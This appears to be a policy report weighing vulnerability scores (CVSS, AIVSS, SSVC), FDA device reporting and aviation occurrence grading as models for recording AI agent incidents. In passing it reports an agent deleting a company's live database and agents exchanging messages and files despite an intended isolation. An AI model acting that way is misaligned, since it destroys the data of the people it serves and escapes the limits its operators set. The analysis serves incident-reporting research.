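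Independent second scores are one way to catch such inconsistencies, but they are becoming rarer. The NVD used to provide its own score for every CVE, even if the organisation that registered the flaw had already given one. In April 2026 NIST announced that it would no longer do so routinely, to avoid duplicate work and focus its resources. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that NIST now adds its own analysis only to the CVEs it considers most important, and leaves out those that the NVD published before 1 March 2026. Anyone can email NIST to request a separate score or the analysis of a CVE it has passed over, but it acts on analysis requests only as resources allow.

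Under that policy, a reader looking up a new flaw like EchoLeak would often see only the vendor's score. Vendors have a motive to play down flaws in their own products, although Microsoft gave EchoLeak the higher of the two scores. Losing the comparison may matter more, because readers can't tell from a single published vector that another competent scorer would have chosen different values.

The pressure on the NVD comes from the volume of disclosures. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November, or roughly 310 a day. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for an era in which AI finds vulnerabilities. An agent incident scheme that relied on a central office to regrade every report could face the same problem.

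### When severity stands in for risk

The second main complaint in *Towards Improving CVSS* was that organisations use CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, though the scores were designed to measure only technical severity. Government policy has encouraged this. In 2019 CISA's Binding Operational Directive 19-02 gave US federal agencies 15 days to fix critical vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high ones, whether or not anyone was exploiting them. If EchoLeak had been in software that agencies ran themselves, Microsoft's score would have given them 15 days to fix it and the NVD's score would have given them 30.

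FIRST has long agreed that base scores should not be used this way. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), notes that version 3.1 emphasised the point and that a base score needs to be combined with information about exposure and threats. FIRST's version 4.0 user guide (2023) has a section titled "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* sets out stages for adding threat and environmental information to the base scores an organisation receives.

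This is sound advice, but it leaves most of the work to users. A hospital with a two-person IT team cannot assess its exposure to 310 new flaws a day by hand. It will probably sort by base score, which is available without any extra work. FIRST recommends automating the threat data, which should help, but someone still has to record which systems matter and how they are protected.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also hosts, separately estimates the probability that somebody will exploit each CVE in the next 30 days. A second Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-59252, has the same CVSS vector and 9.3 score as EchoLeak but a much lower EPSS probability. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it as about 0.5%, higher than that of 40% of vulnerabilities. GCVE lists EchoLeak's as about 7.2% on 16 November 2026, higher than that of 94%. The readings come from different dates, so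 the fourteenfold difference is only a rough comparison.

EPSS has limits too. EchoLeak was in a service that only Microsoft hosts, and Microsoft had already listed an official fix, so a 7.2% chance of exploitation is hard to interpret for a Copilot customer today. The estimate also leaves out the consequences of an attack, although a 7.2% chance of one on a test server matters much less than a 0.5% chance of one on a payroll system.

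Carnegie Mellon's alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces the score with a decision tree. In the version CISA uses, an analyst assesses whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, whether the attacker would gain partial or total control, and how much the organisation's mission and the public's well-being depend on the system. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from keeping track of the flaw to acting on it at once. Two organisations can properly reach different decisions about the same flaw, because one may depend on the product far more than the other.

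For EchoLeak, CISA recorded no exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and total technical impact. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) preserves an earlier entry, dated 11 June 2025, that rated the impact "partial". By 14 June CISA had changed it to "total". A decision tree makes such a change easy to see and avoids false precision, but even its simple answers depend on judgement.

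The two approaches are also compatible. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon team behind SSVC, has modelled CVSS version 4.0 as a set of decision tables that lead directly to a band such as "high", without a numeric score. The decision tables seem the better part of the design to copy for agent incidents. A short list of answered questions would preserve the reasons for a grade, and nobody would have to justify a precise score.

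### A flaw is not an event

CVSS grades what an attacker could do with a flaw, whether or not anyone does it. The weakness in the Medicare portal would get the same score whether OpenAI's model had copied only aggregate statistics, a criminal had taken everything within reach, or nobody had found the flaw. Security teams want such a score before an attack, but an incident report has to record what happened, to whom and for how long.

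Many agent incidents involve no vulnerability to score. Replit's agent used access it already had to delete a live database. Under FIRST's rules, the impact metrics count only what an attacker gains, or the harm done, by exploiting a vulnerability. This incident involved no attacker and no exploit, so if a scorer filled in the metrics anyway, all three impact values would be "none" and the formula would return 0. The visa applications are similar, because the model submitted a form that the State Department had put on its website for people to submit.

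Pustozerova and colleagues trace this to an assumption in ordinary security reporting that a malicious outsider attacks a system and the system's operator is the victim. With agents, the direction can be reversed, and outsiders may need protection from the system. Kumar and colleagues' registry suggests that a scale for flaws would then miss many harmful incidents. Only two of its 199 records of vulnerabilities that researchers or companies disclosed responsibly involved real harm, compared with 87 of its 92 records of failures with no adversary. Harmless mistakes rarely become public, so the second proportion is a poor guide to how often agents fail badly. But a system that grades only exploitable flaws could not have scored any of those 87 cases.

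## AIVSS: extending vulnerability scores to AI agents

The same flaw can do more damage in an agent than in ordinary software. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, gives the example of an SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field. This is already dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an autonomous agent could read the database, interpret the results and email the data to a competitor. CVSS has no metrics for an agent's autonomy or memory, so OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS score and adjusts it for ten features of the agent.

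OWASP has changed the formula completely between drafts. TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) dates version 0.5 to 30 July 2025. Huang, one of the project's leaders, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that version 1.0 would follow in 2026, but version 0.8 still seems to be the latest.

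### The ten factors

OWASP calls the ten features "risk amplification factors", and an assessor scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table summarizes the criteria in version 0.8.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within narrow limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of databases or cloud accounts |
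| Natural language | Structured inputs only | Used to look things up, not to act | Prompts directly drive planning and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full logs | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
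| Memory | None | Current session only | Lasts across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, for example by tool | Takes on different roles as it runs |
| Other agents | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

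The scores add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10. Version 0.5 used nearly the same list, with planning ability in place of natural language.

All ten factors carry equal weight, which is hard to defend. An agent's freedom to act alone in a live system surely matters more to a potential victim than whether its instructions are in plain English. Some factors also barely distinguish one agent from another. OWASP gives opacity a full point in all ten of its worked examples, and most agents built on language models would probably get a full point for natural language.

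### Version 0.5: an average that lowers the score

OWASP used this formula in version 0.5:

AIVSS = ((CVSS base score + factor sum) / 2) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier reflects how close a flaw is to being used in real attacks. It is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The default is 0.97, for a flaw with a known exploit that may not be in wide use.

Suppose a flaw has a base score of 9.3 (critical) and the agent has a factor sum of 5. The average is 7.15, which the default multiplier lowers to 6.9 (medium). Taking account of the agent's autonomy, tools and memory therefore makes the flaw look less severe. With the default multiplier, the result exceeds 9.3 only if the agent gets full points on all ten factors, which raises it to 9.4.

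OWASP chose the average deliberately, to give the flaw and the agent equal weight. One of its examples is a supply-chain attack, in which someone plants malicious code in an open-source library and takes over the host computer as soon as the agent starts. The base score is 9.3, but the factor sum is only 1 because the agent's abilities add little to the attack. The final score is 5.0, and OWASP comments that the low factor sum "correctly moderates the very high CVSS score". (Elsewhere the same document gives this case a factor sum of 2 and a final score of 5.5.)

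OWASP is right that the agent's abilities barely matter in this attack, but that is a reason to leave the score at 9.3, since the attacker still controls the whole machine. Eight of the ten worked examples in version 0.5 have this problem of scoring lower than their own CVSS base. One stays the same and one rises.

### Version 0.8: an uplift and a discount

Version 0.8 replaces the average with two steps:

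Uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift fills part of the gap between the base score and 10. For a base score of 9.3, the gap is 0.7. A factor sum of 5 and the default multiplier add 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 0.34, for a total of 9.64, which rounds to 9.6. The uplift cannot be negative, which removes the flaw in version 0.5.

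The mitigation factor then lowers the total if the operator has defences in place. The default is 1, for weak or no mitigation. It drops to 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation. The table shows the results for a base score of 9.3 and a threat multiplier of 0.97.

| Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8, weak or no mitigation | Version 0.8, partial mitigation | Version 0.8, strong mitigation |
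|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

Under version 0.8 a score can still be lower than its CVSS base, but only because of the defences, which is a more sensible reason. The size of the discount is harder to justify. No flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, so none can be rated high or critical, whatever it would let an attacker do. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional and says it came from "framework design consensus" and will be calibrated against real deployments. The discount also makes the score reflect risk more and severity less, because some defences make an attack less likely to succeed but no less harmful if it does.

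OWASP now scores the supply-chain example at 9.7. The scenario is essentially the same, but the factor sum has risen from 1 to 6.5. Most of the increase in the score comes from the new formula, which would have given 9.4 with the old factor sum. When the base score is this high, even a large disagreement about the agent's factors barely changes the result.

The uplift may also count some features twice. OWASP tells assessors to set the CVSS metrics for damage to other systems according to everything the agent can reach through its tools and other agents. Assessors then score tools and other agents again as factors. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which scores the risks of add-on skills for agents, gives less weight to two of its five dimensions because they often overlap with CVSS impact metrics.

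### Too many high scores

The new formula creates a different problem when the base score is low. If an agent has a factor sum of 7.5, a trivial flaw with a base score of 0.1 gets an AIVSS score of 7.3 by default, which is rated high. Every flaw in that agent would be rated high or critical unless the agent's operator could show effective mitigation. Seven of OWASP's ten examples have a factor sum of at least 7.5.

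The severity ratings of the ten examples rose from four high, five medium and one low in version 0.5 to seven critical and three high in version 0.8.

When a flaw's score shows a large uplift, such as from 2.1 to 7.1, OWASP advises the operator to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the flaw alone would do little. This is good advice for someone designing an agent, but it is less helpful to a security team deciding which of 100 flaws in one agent to fix first, since OWASP also tells users not to rank findings by their decimals within the same severity band.

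### Ordinal scores in a formula

AIVSS scores are ordinal, and OWASP warns users not to average them across findings. It recommends treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent but acting on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because 6.8 is medium and 7.2 is high.

Version 0.8 of AIVSS adds up scores for ten ordered categories and divides by ten, which is the kind of averaging that OWASP tells users to avoid. This leaves the formula open to the objection that Spring and colleagues raised against the CVSS formula.

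A debatable score on a single factor can change a vulnerability's severity band. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is 2.1, the factor sum is 6.5 and the final score is 7.1, which is high. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goal. But under OWASP's criteria, a full point is for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Half a point, which is for agents that can change only their prompts or settings, seems closer and would lower the final score to 6.7, which is medium.

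It is also unclear whether assessors should score what the agent can do or what the attack requires. The criteria describe the agent, but in an example about a deepfake used for extortion, OWASP gives memory a 0 because the attack does not need it. Two careful assessors could therefore give the same agent quite different factor sums.

OWASP is also developing a version of SSVC, the decision-tree method, for AI agents. It intends organisations to use this version alongside AIVSS to turn severity bands into decisions about what to fix.

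### Tests of agreement and accuracy

Outside researchers have begun to test whether experts agree on AIVSS grades. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used AIVSS to score 48 threats to AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents. Eight threats reached the high band in at least one of the five ways of deploying AP2 they studied. They also ran a study with eight raters to test whether independent experts reproduce their severity bands. The study covers a single protocol and uses the version 0.5 average, so it cannot establish whether assessors agree under version 0.8. The threat scores also depend on the version, because version 0.8 gives higher scores for the same base score, factor sum and default settings.

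OWASP's own evidence is a December 2025 survey in which project contributors ranked its ten risk categories. They put access control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In OWASP's scored examples, those categories rank joint third, seventh and last. The survey therefore gives the formula little support, but the mismatch does not show that the formula is wrong, because each example covers only one scenario and the goal manipulation example is deliberately mild.

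OWASP also reports that the average scores for the ten risks were close together, spanning at most 31% of the possible range, and takes this as support for its multi-factor approach. But the averages could be close even if the experts disagreed. If half of them ranked a risk first and half ranked it last, its average would fall in the middle.

No published study appears to have tested whether higher AIVSS scores predict more harm. Such a test would be difficult because researchers would need to score many flaws in advance, find out which ones led to incidents, and account for how heavily people used each agent. Until someone does this, the scores are best understood as structured expert opinion.

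### From flaws to incidents

Like CVSS, AIVSS scores vulnerabilities rather than incidents. OWASP's reporting template allows a CVSS base score of 0, which the Replit database deletion would receive. Under the version 0.8 formula, the AIVSS score would then depend entirely on the agent's features. An agent with a factor sum of 7.5 would score 7.3 whether it had deleted a company's live database, deleted one spare file or done nothing wrong.

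The template records the system, the assessor, the date of the assessment, the CVSS vector and the ten factor scores. It has no dedicated fields for when an event happened, who was harmed or whether they recovered.

Adding the factors to a grade for actual harm would be a mistake, because the harm already reflects them. A firm that loses €40,000 to a misdirected payment has lost the same amount whether or not its agent has long-term memory, though the agent's features may explain why the loss was so large.

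The list of factors is more useful for describing an agent's exposure. Replit's agent could act alone on a live database, so it would probably get full points for autonomy and tools. Replit's chief executive promised to separate development databases from live ones, which could reduce the autonomy score to 0.5 if it confined the agent to development work. A report that recorded the factor scores before and after this fix would show what had changed.

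AIVSS's list of factors would need additions. It has no separate factor for whether people can undo an agent's actions, although Lemkin's ability to restore his data did more than anything else to limit the harm at Replit. *SkillVetBench* rates both whether an action's effects can be undone and how far harm could spread.

Exposure matters most for near misses, which leave no harm to measure. If a bank clerk stops a bad payment, a grader could still record that the agent was able to send money without approval and had access to every supplier account. The grader could then estimate the potential loss from facts about the agent and its accounts, with less guesswork about what might have happened.

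However, an assessor who relies on the operator's description of the agent may get the exposure wrong. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI intended to keep its agents isolated from one another, so an assessor working from that plan would have scored "other agents" as 0, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files. An incident report would therefore need to record both what the operator intended the agent to be able to do and what it could actually do.

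## Medical device adverse event reporting

The US reporting system for medical devices records events, whereas vulnerability scores rate flaws. Hospitals, importers and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report some malfunctions that harmed nobody. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects the reports in a public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Reporters choose an event type, usually death, injury or malfunction, instead of rating severity on a numbered scale. The event type largely determines who must receive the report.

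### Who reports what to whom

The duties come from Part 803, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021). The eCFR sections *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* and *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* still contained the same duties in mid-2026.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
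| Hospital or other user facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 work days |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 calendar days |

A manufacturer must report within 5 work days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. Distributors must keep records but do not have to report. Doctors' offices do not count as user facilities, though doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA removes voluntary reporters' names before releasing their reports.

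An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or requires treatment to prevent permanent damage. A serious injury is reportable if the device may have contributed to it, even without proof that the device was responsible. User error counts as a contribution. Part 803 states that a report is not necessarily an admission of fault. Without that clause, a company's lawyers would have a strong reason to delay a report until the cause was certain.

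Giving duties to several parties makes sense because each knows something different: the hospital sees the patient, while the manufacturer can test the device and compare reports from many hospitals. The manufacturer must also investigate every event and try to fill the gaps in a hospital's report. If a thousand firms each lost €200 to the same payment agent, a similar rule would bring all their reports to the one company that could connect them. It would help outsiders such as Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police less, because a duty on users does not cover people who were not using the agent.

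The US deadlines are long enough that, if a hospital and a manufacturer both take all the time they have, the FDA learns of a serious injury about 44 days after the hospital's staff did. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators, lists shorter limits for deaths, of 10 days in the EU and Canada and 24 hours in China. The US deadline also runs from the day somebody becomes aware of the event, so it doesn't limit how long detection can take. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal would have met a 30-day limit of this kind, even though it came 83 days after the breach.

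### Malfunctions that hurt nobody

A manufacturer must report a malfunction if it would be "likely" to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again in the same device or a similar one the manufacturer sells. As a result, many near misses are reported. According to the FDA, malfunctions make up most of the reports it receives each year.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two adverse event reports about a platform hospital staff use to monitor patients remotely. Both times, the platform failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither failure led to a severe outcome, but another missed alert could kill someone. A system that collected only reports of injuries would not have recorded either failure.

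The recurrence test also suggests a way to handle the misdirected €40,000 payment. The AI Incident Database's criterion is whether something outside the system prevented the harm, which is hard to decide when an employee has to approve the payment, because the employee may or may not count as part of the system. The recurrence test depends on what would probably happen next time. If a spending limit blocks every payment of that size, a repeat would probably be harmless and the firm need not report it. If a clerk happened to notice a wrong name, the next misdirected payment could easily go through. An employee who approves 300 payments a day is more like the clerk than the spending limit, whether or not the employee is part of the system.

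The manufacturer decides what is "likely", and Part 803 sets no probability threshold. A company can decide not to report if someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a nurse or a biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that a repeat would not be dangerous. The company must keep the information behind that decision, and FDA staff can inspect it. This is a useful safeguard because it leaves evidence of what the company chose not to report.

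The test also applies only to malfunctions, where a device fails to meet its specifications or perform as intended. The model that sent the false homicide tip arguably did what Anthropic had told it to. A rule for agents would need to cover dangerous instructions as well as failures to follow instructions.

### One report, seven groups of codes

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, maintains a shared set of codes for adverse event reports. The FDA uses these codes, and its seven code types match the forum's seven groups. A guide to the codes, IMDRF (2026), includes an example about AI software that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia so that doctors can read urgent ones first.

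In the example, the software fails to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease. The diagnosis comes late, and the patient gets much worse and needs intensive care. The manufacturer finds that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses, and that the software had classified signs of pneumonia as normal variation. The problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions.

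| Question | Codes in the example |
|---|---|
| What was wrong with the device? (A) | A090803, false negative result |
| Which part was involved? (G) | G02008, computer software |
| How did the manufacturer investigate? (B) | B24, review of the event log; B15, analysis of information from the user or a third party |
| What did it find? (C) | C1010, AI training or validation problem |
| What was the root cause? (D) | D19, cause traced to AI training or validation |
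| What signs or symptoms did the patient have? (E) | E0733, pneumonia |
| What were the consequences for the patient? (F) | F13, misdiagnosis; F04, delayed diagnosis; F05, delayed treatment; F30, disease progression; F07, worsening of an existing condition |

Nobody would know all of this at the start. Under US rules, the hospital would have 10 work days to tell the manufacturer about the serious injury, and the manufacturer would then have 30 days to tell the FDA. The manufacturer's first report could record the false negative and the harm, with the placeholder codes B21, C21 and D16 to show that the investigation was unfinished and that the missing findings were not an oversight. When the manufacturer learned about the training data, it would have another 30 days to send a supplement with the original report's number and only the new or corrected information. The A code would stay the same,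 because it describes the problem as people observed it at the time.

Reports on AI agent incidents could use the same arrangement. A numbered supplement would have put OpenAI's correction about the Medicare credentials next to the mistake in its first email. Separate codes for what happened and why let people disagree about the cause without changing the record of the event. Researchers could also search by either code alone, for example to find every false negative or every training problem.

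None of the five consequence codes in the example records the stay in intensive care, and none of the seven groups shows how many other patients the software missed. The codes also omit the version number, which has to go in the device details or the written description. The pneumonia code is debatable, because under the guide reporters should not code conditions that the patient already had, and this patient had pneumonia before the software missed it. Ordinary reports will be open to similar disputes if the official examples are.

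Still, there is some evidence that people can apply the codes consistently. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two investigators independently sorted 179 manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, with high agreement (kappa = 0.80). But both investigators belonged to the same research team and used only the 27 broadest categories of device problem. Thousands of company employees choosing among the detailed codes would probably agree less often.

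The detailed codes are also useful only if reporters choose them. In openFDA, the agency's public data service, the second most common device problem code for April to August 2026 was "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", with 156,996 uses. This is the parent category of "false negative result", and IMDRF calls it too broad for cases where a more precise term fits. Reporters also chose "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" 15,295 times.

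Anyone can propose a new term. According to IMDRF's *Adverse Events Terminology*, requests received by 1 September get a decision the following March. A term for a new kind of failure discovered on 2 September would therefore wait about 18 months for a decision. That delay may be acceptable for hip implants, but AI agents develop new abilities and new ways to fail much faster.

### Deaths in other categories

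The event type matters because the FDA routinely reviews every report filed as a death, but not every report of other types. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse* (2021), a study in JAMA Internal Medicine, measured how many reports of deaths were not filed as deaths. The researchers used a language-processing program to search MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". They found 290,141 reports. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths and the rest as injuries, malfunctions or other events, or without an event type.

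A phrase that suggests death does not prove that the patient died, so the researchers read a random sample of 1,000 reports that contained such a phrase but were not filed as deaths. The patient had died in 23% of the sample, which implies about 31,552 such deaths overall if the sample was typical. Adding these to the 151,145 reports filed as deaths gives about 182,700 deaths, 17% of which were filed under other categories.

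Some of these labels may have been correct. The FDA requires the death category if the device may have contributed or the cause of death is unknown, but a hospital patient can also die of something clearly unrelated. Even so, it is a serious weakness that tens of thousands of deaths fall outside the category that gets routine review. A fairly simple remedy would be for the form to ask separately whether the patient died and whether the device might have contributed, and for software to flag any report whose description contradicts the answers. Incident forms for AI agents could likewise ask whether data was lost before asking whose fault it was.

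### Late reports and hidden reports

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a 2025 study of 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. The researchers compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

| When the report arrived | Reports | Share |
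|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline includes 685,094 reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports were definitely late by the manufacturers' own dates, which is 16% of the reports with usable dates. Two-thirds of these were more than 180 days old when they arrived. They included 1,004 reports of deaths.

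Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so much of the problem could come from a few companies' procedures. Late reports were also more common for the highest-risk class of device (22.4%) than for the lowest (6.9%). The researchers could not tell why companies reported late or whether the delays harmed anyone. They also relied on dates the companies supplied, and a company could hide a delay by entering a later date. For agent incidents, system logs could provide an independent check on when a developer first had the information.

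Medical device adverse events are still underreported. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports on a study that found the FDA had let some companies submit "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. The researchers estimated that at least 12,000 adverse events went uncounted as a result.

For about two decades, the FDA also kept many reports out of public view. Part 803 allows the agency to exempt a company from filing individual reports and accept periodic ones instead. Under an arrangement called Alternative Summary Reporting, manufacturers of some devices sent the agency summaries that it did not put in MAUDE. Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of this in 2019. In 2016, for example, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000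 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have missed almost all of them. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released data on about 5.7 million incidents.

Summaries can save reviewers from reading thousands of nearly identical reports, and an agent that makes the same small mistake in a thousand firms could produce just as many. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* describes a newer programme, started in August 2018, that lets certain manufacturers summarise malfunctions. According to Ren and colleagues, 552 of the 903 AI-enabled devices they studied were eligible for it. But one summary can cover many events, so anyone who uses MAUDE to count events needs to know how many each summary covers, as well as the number of reports.

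### Missing reports and missing denominators

Many events never reach the FDA or its foreign counterparts. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from overlapping but different groups of surveys, whose results varied widely, so the gap is only approximate. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites an estimate from Australia that official reports cover about 0.5% of adverse device events. It also notes that people report deaths more often than less serious events. Because reporting rates differ by severity, a single correction factor cannot recover the true total for every category.

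The reports that do arrive can be hard to interpret. KFF Health News (formerly Kaiser Health News) found more than 4,500 reports since August 2017 in which an implanted heart pump, the HeartMate 3, may have caused or contributed to a death. In nearly 90% of them, the manufacturer said it had found no problem with the pump or how people had used it. The manufacturer may be judging its own product too leniently, or it may be reporting cautiously, as the rules require, because people with failing hearts often die for other reasons. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many people have the pump, how long they have had it and how many similar patients die without it, none of which is recorded in MAUDE.

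A low count can be just as misleading. Babic and colleagues point out that a product may have many reports because its manufacturer is conscientious. If regulators or journalists ranked agent developers by number of incidents, the developer that searched its old logs most carefully could rank last, below developers that never looked and so had nothing to report.

### What MAUDE records about AI

AI-enabled devices rarely appear in MAUDE. Ren and colleagues searched it for all 903 that the FDA had listed by August 2024 and found reports on only 52. They also searched for European safety notices, and 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. They matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some, but the result suggests that problems serious enough for a recall often don't appear in public reports.

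Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI-enabled devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. About 91% of the reports were malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. Important fields were often empty:

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
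| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

These gaps matter more for AI than for a steel implant, because software that works well in one hospital may perform badly on patients in another. MAUDE also has no severity field apart from the event type, so when the microbe system names the wrong organism, the record does not show whether a doctor noticed at once or a patient got the wrong antibiotic for a week.

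The event type can also mislead. Only two of the 943 reports were classified as deaths, and according to their descriptions, neither death was related to the device. Babic and colleagues also object to an "injury" report from HeartFlow, a heart-scan analysis company, in which an analyst's mistake, not the software, had led to a false negative. Their criticism seems too strong, because Part 803 expressly includes injuries that result from user error. The event type records what happened to the patient, and the analyst's mistake belongs in the cause codes. Leaving out human error would be worse for AI agents, since a person often sets the permissions that allow an agent's mistake to do damage.

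Some AI errors cannot be detected from any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. If the predictions were accurate, about 80 would. But each prediction allows a 20% chance of no disease, so no doctor could tell from one healthy patient that the device had malfunctioned. The error appears only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the results, which Part 803 does not require hospitals to do. Performance can also decline gradually as the patient population changes, without any single event that a hospital would think to report.

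In the pneumonia example, the manufacturer traced one missed case to its training data, which shows that a single report can sometimes expose a wider fault. But that depended on a patient becoming ill enough for someone to investigate. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send quarterly updates on changes to a device's training data, conditions of use and performance across patient groups. The FDA may soon revise some of its advice, as AI is among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

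Agents can make errors of this kind too. Suppose a company spends €50 million a year through a purchasing agent that consistently chooses suppliers charging 2% more than equally good ones. The company loses about €1 million a year, but employees would probably never report the loss on an incident form, because no single order looks like an incident. A quarterly comparison of the agent's prices with the market could reveal it. If the company also published the number of orders, it would supply the denominator that MAUDE lacks.

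## Aviation occurrence reporting and risk classification

The recurrence test in the US medical device rules determines whether a near miss must be reported, but it does not grade how close the event came to causing harm. European aviation authorities do, scoring each event by the worst accident it was likely to lead to and the safeguards that remained to prevent it. An event in which nobody was hurt can therefore rank above an accident with injuries, which makes the method worth considering for AI agents. Aviation also shows that reports achieve little if nobody acts on them. Pilots and controllers had described close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport for years before a collision there killed 67 people in January 2025.

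### Accidents, serious incidents and incidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, defines the basic levels of aviation occurrence in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The annex's thirteenth edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), replaced all earlier editions on 28 November 2024.

Aviation uses "occurrence" as the general term for accidents, serious incidents and incidents. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's air accident bureau (BAAI), defines an accident as an event between the time someone first boards an aircraft to fly and the time everyone has got off, in which somebody suffers a fatal or serious injury or the aircraft suffers certain kinds of damage or structural failure. CAA Sri Lanka's *Aircraft accident and incidents* defines an incident as any other event that affects or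 could affect safe operation, and a serious incident as one in which an accident was highly probable. Aviation's "incident" is therefore nearly the opposite of the OECD's, which requires harm.

According to *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*, from the Dutch air traffic control organisation LVNL, an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result. Investigators must therefore decide what counts as a "highly probable" accident when none occurred. Hong Kong's Air Accident Investigation Authority (AAIA) considers the most credible way the event could have escalated and how effective the remaining defences were. If few or no defences remained, the incident may count as serious.

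### Who reports in Europe, and how fast

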